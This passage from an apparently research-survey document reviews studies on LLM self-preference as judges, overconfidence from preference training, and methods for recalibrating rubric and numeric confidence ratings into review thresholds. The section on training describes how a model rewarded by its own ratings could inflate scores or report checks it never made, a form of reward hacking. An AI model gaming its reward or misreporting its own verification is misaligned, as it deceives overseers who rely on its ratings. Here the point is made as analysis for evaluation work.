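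On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was comparatively weak for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check. This suggests caution with self-rating levels such as "the answer contains a serious error", which the model has to assign to its own answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric with grades instead of yes-or-no criteria. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other criteria, and ranked them without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions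 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Removing the rubric made almost no difference. When the models ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, the average advantage was 1.26 positions. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not effective against self-preference. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because the instructions allowed the ranking to differ from the rubric scores and the rubric described only the ends of its scale. The test shows that scoring answers on five criteria first does not make the ranking fairer, but it leaves open whether a rubric that defines each level would make the scores fairer.

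The scores themselves showed much less favoritism. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models scored them, yet it ranked them above 94 percent of competing answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the others did. Such differences depend heavily on each judge's general strictness. Averaging over all eight judges cancels out that strictness and leaves models' own answers with an advantage of 0.17 points on the 0 to 5 scale.

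Five of the eight models had average scores within 0.25 points of one another, so even a 0.17-point advantage could move an answer past several competitors. This inflation would be fairly minor for a model that rates only its own work, but it matters more when someone uses the ratings to choose between models. These comparisons don't show whether the judges agree with doctors, because the doctors' review was not yet complete.

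*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings of its own work with human ratings. OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on programming students' answers, and o1 and three researchers scored all of it with the same five-criterion rubric. Compared with the researchers, who did not know who had written the feedback, o1 gave higher scores to its own feedback and lower scores to the assistants'. However, o1 was the only model that wrote feedback, so it may have favored model-written text in general rather than its own in particular.

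Lin found no favoritism when the judges had a rubric that usually included the official answer. The table shows average scores as a share of full marks:

| Judge | Answers by GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges scored Claude's answers slightly higher. After adjusting for this and for the judges' different strictness, the average preference for a judge's own model was −0.0045, which is practically zero. The figures show that only GPT-5.6 Luna scored the other family's answers higher than its own, although Lin writes that both families did so marginally.

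This result may differ from the others because a judge with an official answer can check a response against it without relying on its own beliefs. An objective criterion alone may not help as much, since a judge still has to work out whether a program passes a test. Lin's experiment does not establish this explanation, because eight of the 24 questions had no official answer and Lin does not compare the two families with the answers removed from the other 16. The experiment also included only one model from each family, so, as Lin notes, it can't rule out self-preference in general. A model rating its own work rarely has an official answer, and judges without one also gave higher scores in Lin's study.

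### How training can reward high ratings

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it to follow instructions and to give replies that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how well each version was calibrated on MMLU. The table gives average ECEs for the six models.

| Version and prompt | Percentages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Chat model, plain text prompt | 0.55 | 0.45 |
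| Chat model, answer shown as its own | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Chat model, answer shown as the user's | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Calibration was worse in the chat models even with a plain text prompt. For both formats, this difference accounts for about 70 percent of the increase in ECE between the first row and the third, and the chat format accounts for the rest. This comparison shows that the additional training makes calibration worse, but not which part is responsible.

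The reward models used in this training, which learn from people's preferences, are one likely cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues that found reward models often give higher scores to replies that state high confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a reward model scores a reply ending in "Confidence: 95" slightly higher than the same reply ending in "Confidence: 60". Training then makes the chat model more likely to write 95 after any answer, including a wrong one.

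*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small set of components inside models that raise stated confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. Changing only the ten most influential components made the ratings much better calibrated. This is evidence about how a trained model produces inflated ratings, but it does not show that preference training created those components.

A reward can also favor accurate ratings. If a model states a confidence $r$ in an answer that has a probability $p$ of being correct, and its penalty is the Brier score, the expected penalty is

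$$(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The average penalty is lowest when $r = p$. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.36 if the model states 0.95 and 0.24 if it states 0.60. This kind of training needs answers that someone has already graded.

The risk is greater if a model's own rubric score becomes its reward. The model could increase its reward by writing better answers or by choosing the top level more often, which is usually easier. If a fixed copy of the model gives the score, the model in training can't change the scorer, but it can learn to write answers that the scorer overrates. Descriptors that refer to evidence would help only if something outside the model verified that evidence. Otherwise, the model could learn to report checks that it never made.

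This argument is an inference from how reward training works, and none of the studies described here tested it by training a model on its own ratings. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better, but did not measure this. The problem also applies to free numeric scores, since a model can learn to write 100 as easily as it can learn to pick the top level of a rubric.

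### Showing the answer as the user's

To correct inflated ratings without training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a rating. On MMLU, this cut the average ECE by less than a third for percentages and by about half for labels (see the previous table).

Lower ratings alone would improve the ECE here, since most of the options are wrong. But the Brier scores show that the labels also improved in another way. The last column uses the same test as the earlier comparison of labels and percentages. For answers presented as the user's, it gives the lowest Brier score the labels could have had if they were unrelated to correctness.

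| Model | Brier score, shown as the model's own | Brier score, shown as the user's | Minimum without discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | 0.155 | 0.230 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.382 | 0.353 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.476 | 0.060 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.492 | 0.064 | 0.205 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.496 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.381 | 0.206 | 0.258 |

Once the options were no longer presented as their own, four models scored at least 0.05 below the minimum, so their labels clearly distinguished right options from wrong ones. No model's labels had done this before. Percentages showed no comparable improvement.

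Qwen3 4B's Brier score of 0.060 looks almost too good. It would mean that the model's ratings could be used to pick the right option for at least 83 percent of the questions, although the model answered only 73 percent correctly. Asking about each option separately may bring out knowledge that the model doesn't use when it answers, but the score needs replication.

The remedy could also overcorrect. For example, a model that rates its own answers 90 on average and is right 80 percent of the time rates them 10 points too high. If showing the answers as the user's lowers the ratings by 27 points, they will be 17 points too low. The effects were smaller but still positive on the open-ended tests, which had no list of wrong options to rate. With labels, average ECE fell by 0.18 on MMLU, 0.14 on GSM8K and 0.08 on TruthfulQA.

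In the study by Ansari and colleagues, models favored their own answers without knowing who had written them, and revealing the names reduced the advantage by only 0.09 positions. If a model overrates an answer because it would make the same mistake again, moving the answer to the user's message won't help, because the content stays the same. A different model may not share the mistake. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not eliminate it.

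### Asking for confidence before the answer

A model can also estimate its performance before it answers. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at three levels of difficulty. They asked the models how many questions they could answer correctly, and asked for the answers in a separate prompt. For comparison, the models also answered ten questions and estimated how many they had got right in the same reply, or answered one question at a time with a confidence rating.

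| Model | ECE, one question at a time | ECE, ten answers and an estimate together | ECE, estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

These are averages of the nine results for each model, because the paper mixes up Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o in its own averages. From the first column to the last, the reduction was 58 percent for Claude and 43 percent for GPT-4o, but the paper attributes the 58 percent reduction to GPT-4o.

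The last two columns are the fairer comparison because both use an estimate out of ten. Separating the estimate from the answers reduced ECE for all three models, most for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The benefit came mainly from hard questions, on which the models had been very overconfident. On high school and college biology, which were easy for the models (87 to 96 percent accuracy), estimating without answering gave a higher ECE than rating one answer at a time in five of six cases. For Llama 3 70B on college biology, ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171. Xu and colleagues also found that the estimates of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet changed little with accuracy. For these two models, the method seems to have worked mostly by lowering their usual level of confidence.

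An estimate for ten questions can't show which answers to check, but another method that Xu and colleagues tested rates each answer. It asks the model for several possible answers and a probability for each. Its average ECEs were 0.172 for Llama 3 70B, 0.163 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.217 for GPT-4o. For the first two models, it achieved most of the improvement that estimating without answering did.

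## Turning levels into probabilities and decisions

Changing the prompt can lower inflated ratings, but anyone with enough graded answers can correct the ratings directly. Rubric levels need converting even if they aren't inflated, because "4 of 5" is only a position in an ordered list. It has to be mapped to a probability before anyone can compare it with an accuracy or an error limit.

### Ways to assign a value

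The simplest way to turn levels into probabilities is to space them evenly from 0 to 1. *UQLM* (2025), a software package that estimates the uncertainty of model answers, converts a judge's five-level rating to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This method needs no data, but it treats the top level as certainty and assumes that each step up the scale means the same gain in accuracy.

Another way to turn labels into probabilities is to ask people what each label means to them, as in the survey that Tian and colleagues used. This makes sense for ratings that people will read. But a model may say "likely" about answers that are right half the time, and a survey of readers can't reveal that.

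A single survey value also hides disagreement among readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each hedge as a distribution of the probabilities readers might take it to mean. Language models supplied these readings for the paper's list of hedges. The method uses graded answers to correct the distribution's average but not its spread, because knowing which answers are correct doesn't show how much readers should agree. It then finds the hedges closest to the corrected distribution and has a language model rewrite the answer with them.

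Once the answers have been graded, an analyst can replace each level with the share of answers at that level that were correct. The same method works for free numbers if the analyst first sorts them into groups, and is then called histogram binning. The version in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten answers per group, because the accuracy of a tiny group is mostly chance.

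The analyst can also fit an increasing curve, so that a higher rating never gets a lower probability. Isotonic regression starts from the observed accuracies and pools neighboring levels whenever the lower one has the higher accuracy, until the order is right. Logistic regression, known in this use as Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax + b)}}$$

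For a rubric, $x$ can be the level number. For a stated probability $c$, $x$ is usually the log odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. The log odds are infinite when $c$ is 100 percent, so the analyst first has to lower ratings of 100 percent slightly.

### A worked example

Suppose a model rates 200 of its answers on the five-level rubric shown at the start, and someone grades them all. The counts are made up.

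| Level | Answers | Correct | Equal spacing | Observed accuracy | Isotonic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Almost certainly wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 2. Doubtful | 20 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 3. Even | 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 4. Probable | 50 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5. Almost certain | 120 | 114 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At level 4, 40 of 50 answers are correct, so the observed accuracy is 0.80. Its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.91. The value from equal spacing, 0.75, is well within that range.

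Levels 2 and 3 are in the wrong order. The difference of 0.05 is no evidence that "doubtful" answers are better than "even" ones, because its standard error is 0.19. Isotonic regression pools the two levels and assigns both a probability of 13/30, or 0.43.

The model never used level 1, so that level has no observed accuracy and isotonic regression has no data to fit there. Software usually gives such a level the value of the nearest level with data, and *Pinocchio* (2026) uses this setting for ratings outside the fitted range. Here, "almost certainly wrong" would get a value of 0.43, which seems much too high. The logistic curve gives 0.15, but only by assuming that the trend at the other levels continues.

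Tian and colleagues kept the survey value for any phrase that the model never used on the calibration questions. Under their rule, a phrase that the model used only once would get a value of 0 or 1, depending on whether that one answer was correct. A compromise is to count the survey value as, say, ten extra graded answers. If the survey value is 0.90 and the model used the phrase once, for a wrong answer, the result is 9/11, or 0.82.

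With equal spacing, the ECE for these 200 answers is 0.07. With the observed accuracies it is exactly zero, but only because those values were calculated from the same answers, so testing the correction requires new answers.

### Free numbers can be recalibrated too

None of these corrections requires a rubric. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and rate each answer from 0 to 100. For each model and dataset, Shen fitted the corrections on 200 graded answers and tested them on the rest.

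Average ECE over the 22 combinations fell from 0.34 to 0.06 with Platt scaling and to 0.05 with isotonic regression. Shen writes that both methods improved calibration in every case, but the reported figures show one exception, Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, whose ECE was only 0.023 before recalibration.

Temperature scaling, which drops the constant $b$ from the logistic curve, did much worse than Platt scaling on weak models. It can pull a rating toward 50 percent but can't move it from above 50 percent to below. On ARC, where Gemma 3 1B got only about a quarter of the questions right, temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

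*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar gains for larger differences between tasks. Across three models and seven datasets, isotonic regression lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.21 to 0.04 and helped in 19 of the 21 cases. The target was how well the model does on a question in general, not whether a given response was right.

Recalibration also narrows the gap between words and numbers in the early comparison. On SciQ, GPT-4's labels with fitted values were far better calibrated than its raw numbers. When Tian and colleagues rescaled the numbers with a single fitted parameter, the numbers' ECE fell to 0.084, compared with 0.028 for the labels. On TruthfulQA, the same rescaling reduced the gap between numbers and fitted labels from 0.268 to 0.074. The labels still did better, though they had a separate fitted value for each phrase.

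If graded answers are available, a lower raw ECE is a poor reason to choose either format. The formats can still differ in discrimination, which recalibration with an increasing curve either leaves unchanged or makes coarser. For example, Gemma 3 1B's ratings on ARC were well calibrated after Platt scaling, but their AUROC was still 0.516, so they were almost useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

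A curve fitted to ratings from one prompt will be wrong if a new wording shifts the ratings. A rubric might need fewer graded answers than a free numeric score, since it has only a few levels to estimate. But Platt scaling fits two parameters in either format, so the advantage may be slight.

### Using the same correction on a new task

Graded answers are often available for one task and missing for another. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), 50 graded answers were enough to improve calibration substantially on math problems, but the fitted curves did not always work on other question sets. Llama 3.1 8B got 82 percent of questions right on GSM8K and 35 percent on GSMHard, a harder set. A curve fitted on GSM8K reduced ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but a curve fitted on GSMHard increased ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, presumably because it lowered confidence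 far too much for easy questions.

Self-ratings have the same problem as the confidence measure Ma and colleagues used, which was computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Shen chose a cut-off for each of five models on ARC, aiming for at most 20 percent of the answers above it to be wrong, and then used the same cut-offs on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit there, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

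Verbal expressions of confidence have the same problem. In Liu and Cohan's study, values learned for hedges on one dataset predicted consistency much less well on others. A rubric based on evidence might do better if "a second method gave the same result" implied roughly the same accuracy across datasets. Nobody has compared how well corrections for full rubrics and for free numbers carry over to new datasets, and the multiplication example suggests that question difficulty would interfere with both.

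### What merging levels costs

In the worked example, pooling levels 2 and 3 raises AUROC slightly, from 0.799 to 0.800, because the two levels were in the wrong order. Pooling levels 4 and 5 would lower AUROC to 0.718, even though the combined level, with an accuracy of 154/170, or 0.91, could be perfectly calibrated.

The general rule is simple. Let $R_i$ and $W_i$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers at the lower of two neighboring levels, $R_j$ and $W_j$ the numbers at the higher one, and $R$ and $W$ the totals. Pooling the two levels changes AUROC by

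$$\frac{R_i W_j - R_j W_i}{2RW}$$

The change is negative whenever the higher level is more accurate. The loss is largest when the two levels differ greatly in accuracy and both contain many answers. For levels 4 and 5, the change is (40 × 6 − 114 × 10) / (2 × 167 × 33), or −0.082.

Isotonic regression often merges far more than two levels. In Shen's study, it cut the average number of distinct ratings from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. Some of the merged ratings may have been useful, since 200 graded answers spread over 20 ratings average only ten per rating. Shen prefers Platt scaling because it kept every rating distinct.

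The rule also limits what a rubric can achieve. If a model forms the same judgment in both formats and the rubric only rounds it to five levels, the rubric can't separate two answers that had the same number. Rounding can raise AUROC only by merging numbers that were in the wrong order, and an analyst could make the same correction to the free numbers afterwards. So if a rubric separates right from wrong answers better than recalibrated free numbers do, by more than chance would explain, it must have changed the judgment, for instance by making the model check its answer before rating it.

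In practice, rounding may lose little information because free numbers are already coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of effective levels a model uses by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares of each rating. In the worked example, the shares are 0.10, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.60, so the five-level rubric has about 2.3 effective levels. The free numbers in the paper, from models solving math and coding problems, had fewer than ten effective levels, even after training that rewarded good calibration.

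### Finer scores from a coarse scale

A model that writes "5" may have been close to writing "4". If the service returns token probabilities, an analyst can use them to compute an average level. When a model gives levels 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is

$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4.5$$

Another answer, with probabilities of 0.05 for level 4 and 0.95 for level 5, gets 4.95. The model would most likely write "5" for both, so the written ratings would tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes this argument for judges, whose comparisons become inconsistent because of the lost information.

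The probabilities describe how likely the model is to write each level, not how likely the answer is to be correct, so an average level needs recalibration like any other score. Averaging levels also assumes equal steps between them. The analyst can avoid that assumption by averaging the recalibrated values instead. With the isotonic values from the worked example, the first answer gets 0.1 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.85.

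Most tests of this method use models as judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models compare pairs of responses. In 92 of 120 comparisons between the two methods, the average picked the response people preferred more often than the single most likely judgment did. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each response from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied for 35 percent of the pairs in RewardBench, and the average picked the better response in 69 percent of those ties.

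A longer scale was no substitute for probability-weighted averaging. With 99 levels instead of nine, GPT-4o's ties rose from 17 to 20 percent, while Llama's fell to 24 percent. Asking for reasoning before the score concentrated the probabilities, so averaging helped less. The method could therefore be less useful for rubrics that make a model check its answer first. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines several judges, also found a benefit from probability-weighted scores. Its average rank correlation was 0.31 with weighted scores, 0.26 with written scores and 0.37 with both.

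*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, applied the idea to free numbers. Qwen3-32B classified texts from four datasets and rated its own classifications. Weighting the digits of each rating by their probabilities raised the average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670, but it increased the number of distinct ratings per dataset from a handful to hundreds or thousands.

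Two-digit numbers complicate the calculation. A service returns probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit the model actually wrote, so the researchers had to treat the two digits as independent. If a model is equally likely to write 85 or 90, the tens digit contributes 85 on average. When the model writes 90, the units digit adds 0 and the score is 85, but when it writes 85, the units digit adds 5 and the score is 90. A rubric with single-digit or single-letter levels avoids this problem because one token contains the whole rating.

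Without token probabilities, one can sample the rating several times at a temperature above zero and average the results. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried this with four complete responses per text. The averaged rating had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.678, but the method cost 6.8 times as much as classification alone, compared with 1.7 times for digit weighting.

*A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues, 2025) instead asks a judge to state a probability for every level of its rubric. Confidence in the chosen level is its own probability plus half the probability of each neighboring level, a third of the probability of each level two steps away, and so on. With stated probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for levels 3, 4 and 5, confidence in level 5 would rise from 0.60 to 0.78. The weights aren't fitted to graded answers, so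 the result isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. On the researchers' own conversation data, the full method had a higher AUROC than a simpler prompt that asked for reflection and one confidence rating (0.740 against 0.687), but also a higher ECE (0.175 against 0.080).

### Choosing a threshold

Once a rating stands for a probability, the threshold for releasing an answer without review can be based on how much worse a released error is than a review. If it is ten times as bad, releasing an answer without review makes sense only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten. In the worked example, that means releasing the 120 answers at level 5 and reviewing the rest.

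A limit on the overall error rate leads to a different choice. Levels 4 and 5 together contain 170 answers, of which 90.6 percent are correct, so a system with a 10 percent limit could release them all, even though one in five answers at level 4 is wrong. With an 8 percent limit, it would have to drop level 4 entirely, because no threshold would keep only part of it, and the share of answers released would fall from 85 to 60 percent.

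Free numbers produce the same jumps. On SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95 percent. When Merdjanovska and colleagues rejected the 23.6 percent of classifications with the lowest ratings, the rest were 97.9 percent accurate. To reach 98 percent, they had to reject every classification at the next confidence value too, which brought the total rejected to 39.7 percent. With digit weighting, they could reach 98 percent by rejecting 28.1 percent.

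The target in this example falls just above a step, which makes the number of extra rejections look unusually large. Rejecting some answers at random is also a simpler remedy than digit weighting. The reported figures imply that the 140 classifications between the two thresholds contained about seven errors. Rejecting 24 of the 140 at random would have brought the expected accuracy to 98 percent, with about 26 percent rejected in total. A clinic or a court might object to treating equally rated answers differently, but for bulk classification, random rejection is a reasonable way to reach a target between two steps.

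The number of graded answers also limits how strict a threshold can be. Even if every graded answer at a level is correct, it takes 59 of them to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the level's error rate is below 5 percent. Shen required this kind of guarantee for a limit of 20 percent errors, using 200 graded answers for each combination of model and dataset. Only three of the 22 combinations passed, and none passed with a limit of 10 percent.

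In one of the three successes, Qwen2.5 14B released 99.8 percent of its ARC answers, so its ratings filtered out almost nothing. The ratings were more useful on TruthfulQA, where the same model released 43.6 percent of its answers with an error rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for all its answers. The threshold there was a recalibrated confidence of 0.70, and 86 percent of the released answers were correct. Accuracy was above 70 percent, as expected, because the threshold is the lowest confidence that the system accepts.

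A confidence threshold means little without recalibration. Ferrer et al. asked models acting as graders to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. When they pooled these ratings with confidence computed from token probabilities, 86 percent of the values were above 0.8 and fewer than 1 percent were below 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore send almost nothing to a human grader. Ferrer et al. recommend setting the threshold separately for each model and method, based on the confidence values that combination produces.

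A suitable cut-off can't make up for weak discrimination. On SciEntsBank, a set of short science answers, only 11.5 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's grades could be accepted automatically if at most 5 percent of the accepted grades were allowed to be wrong. The best result for any model in the study was 19.5 percent, so people would have to check at least four grades in five under that limit.
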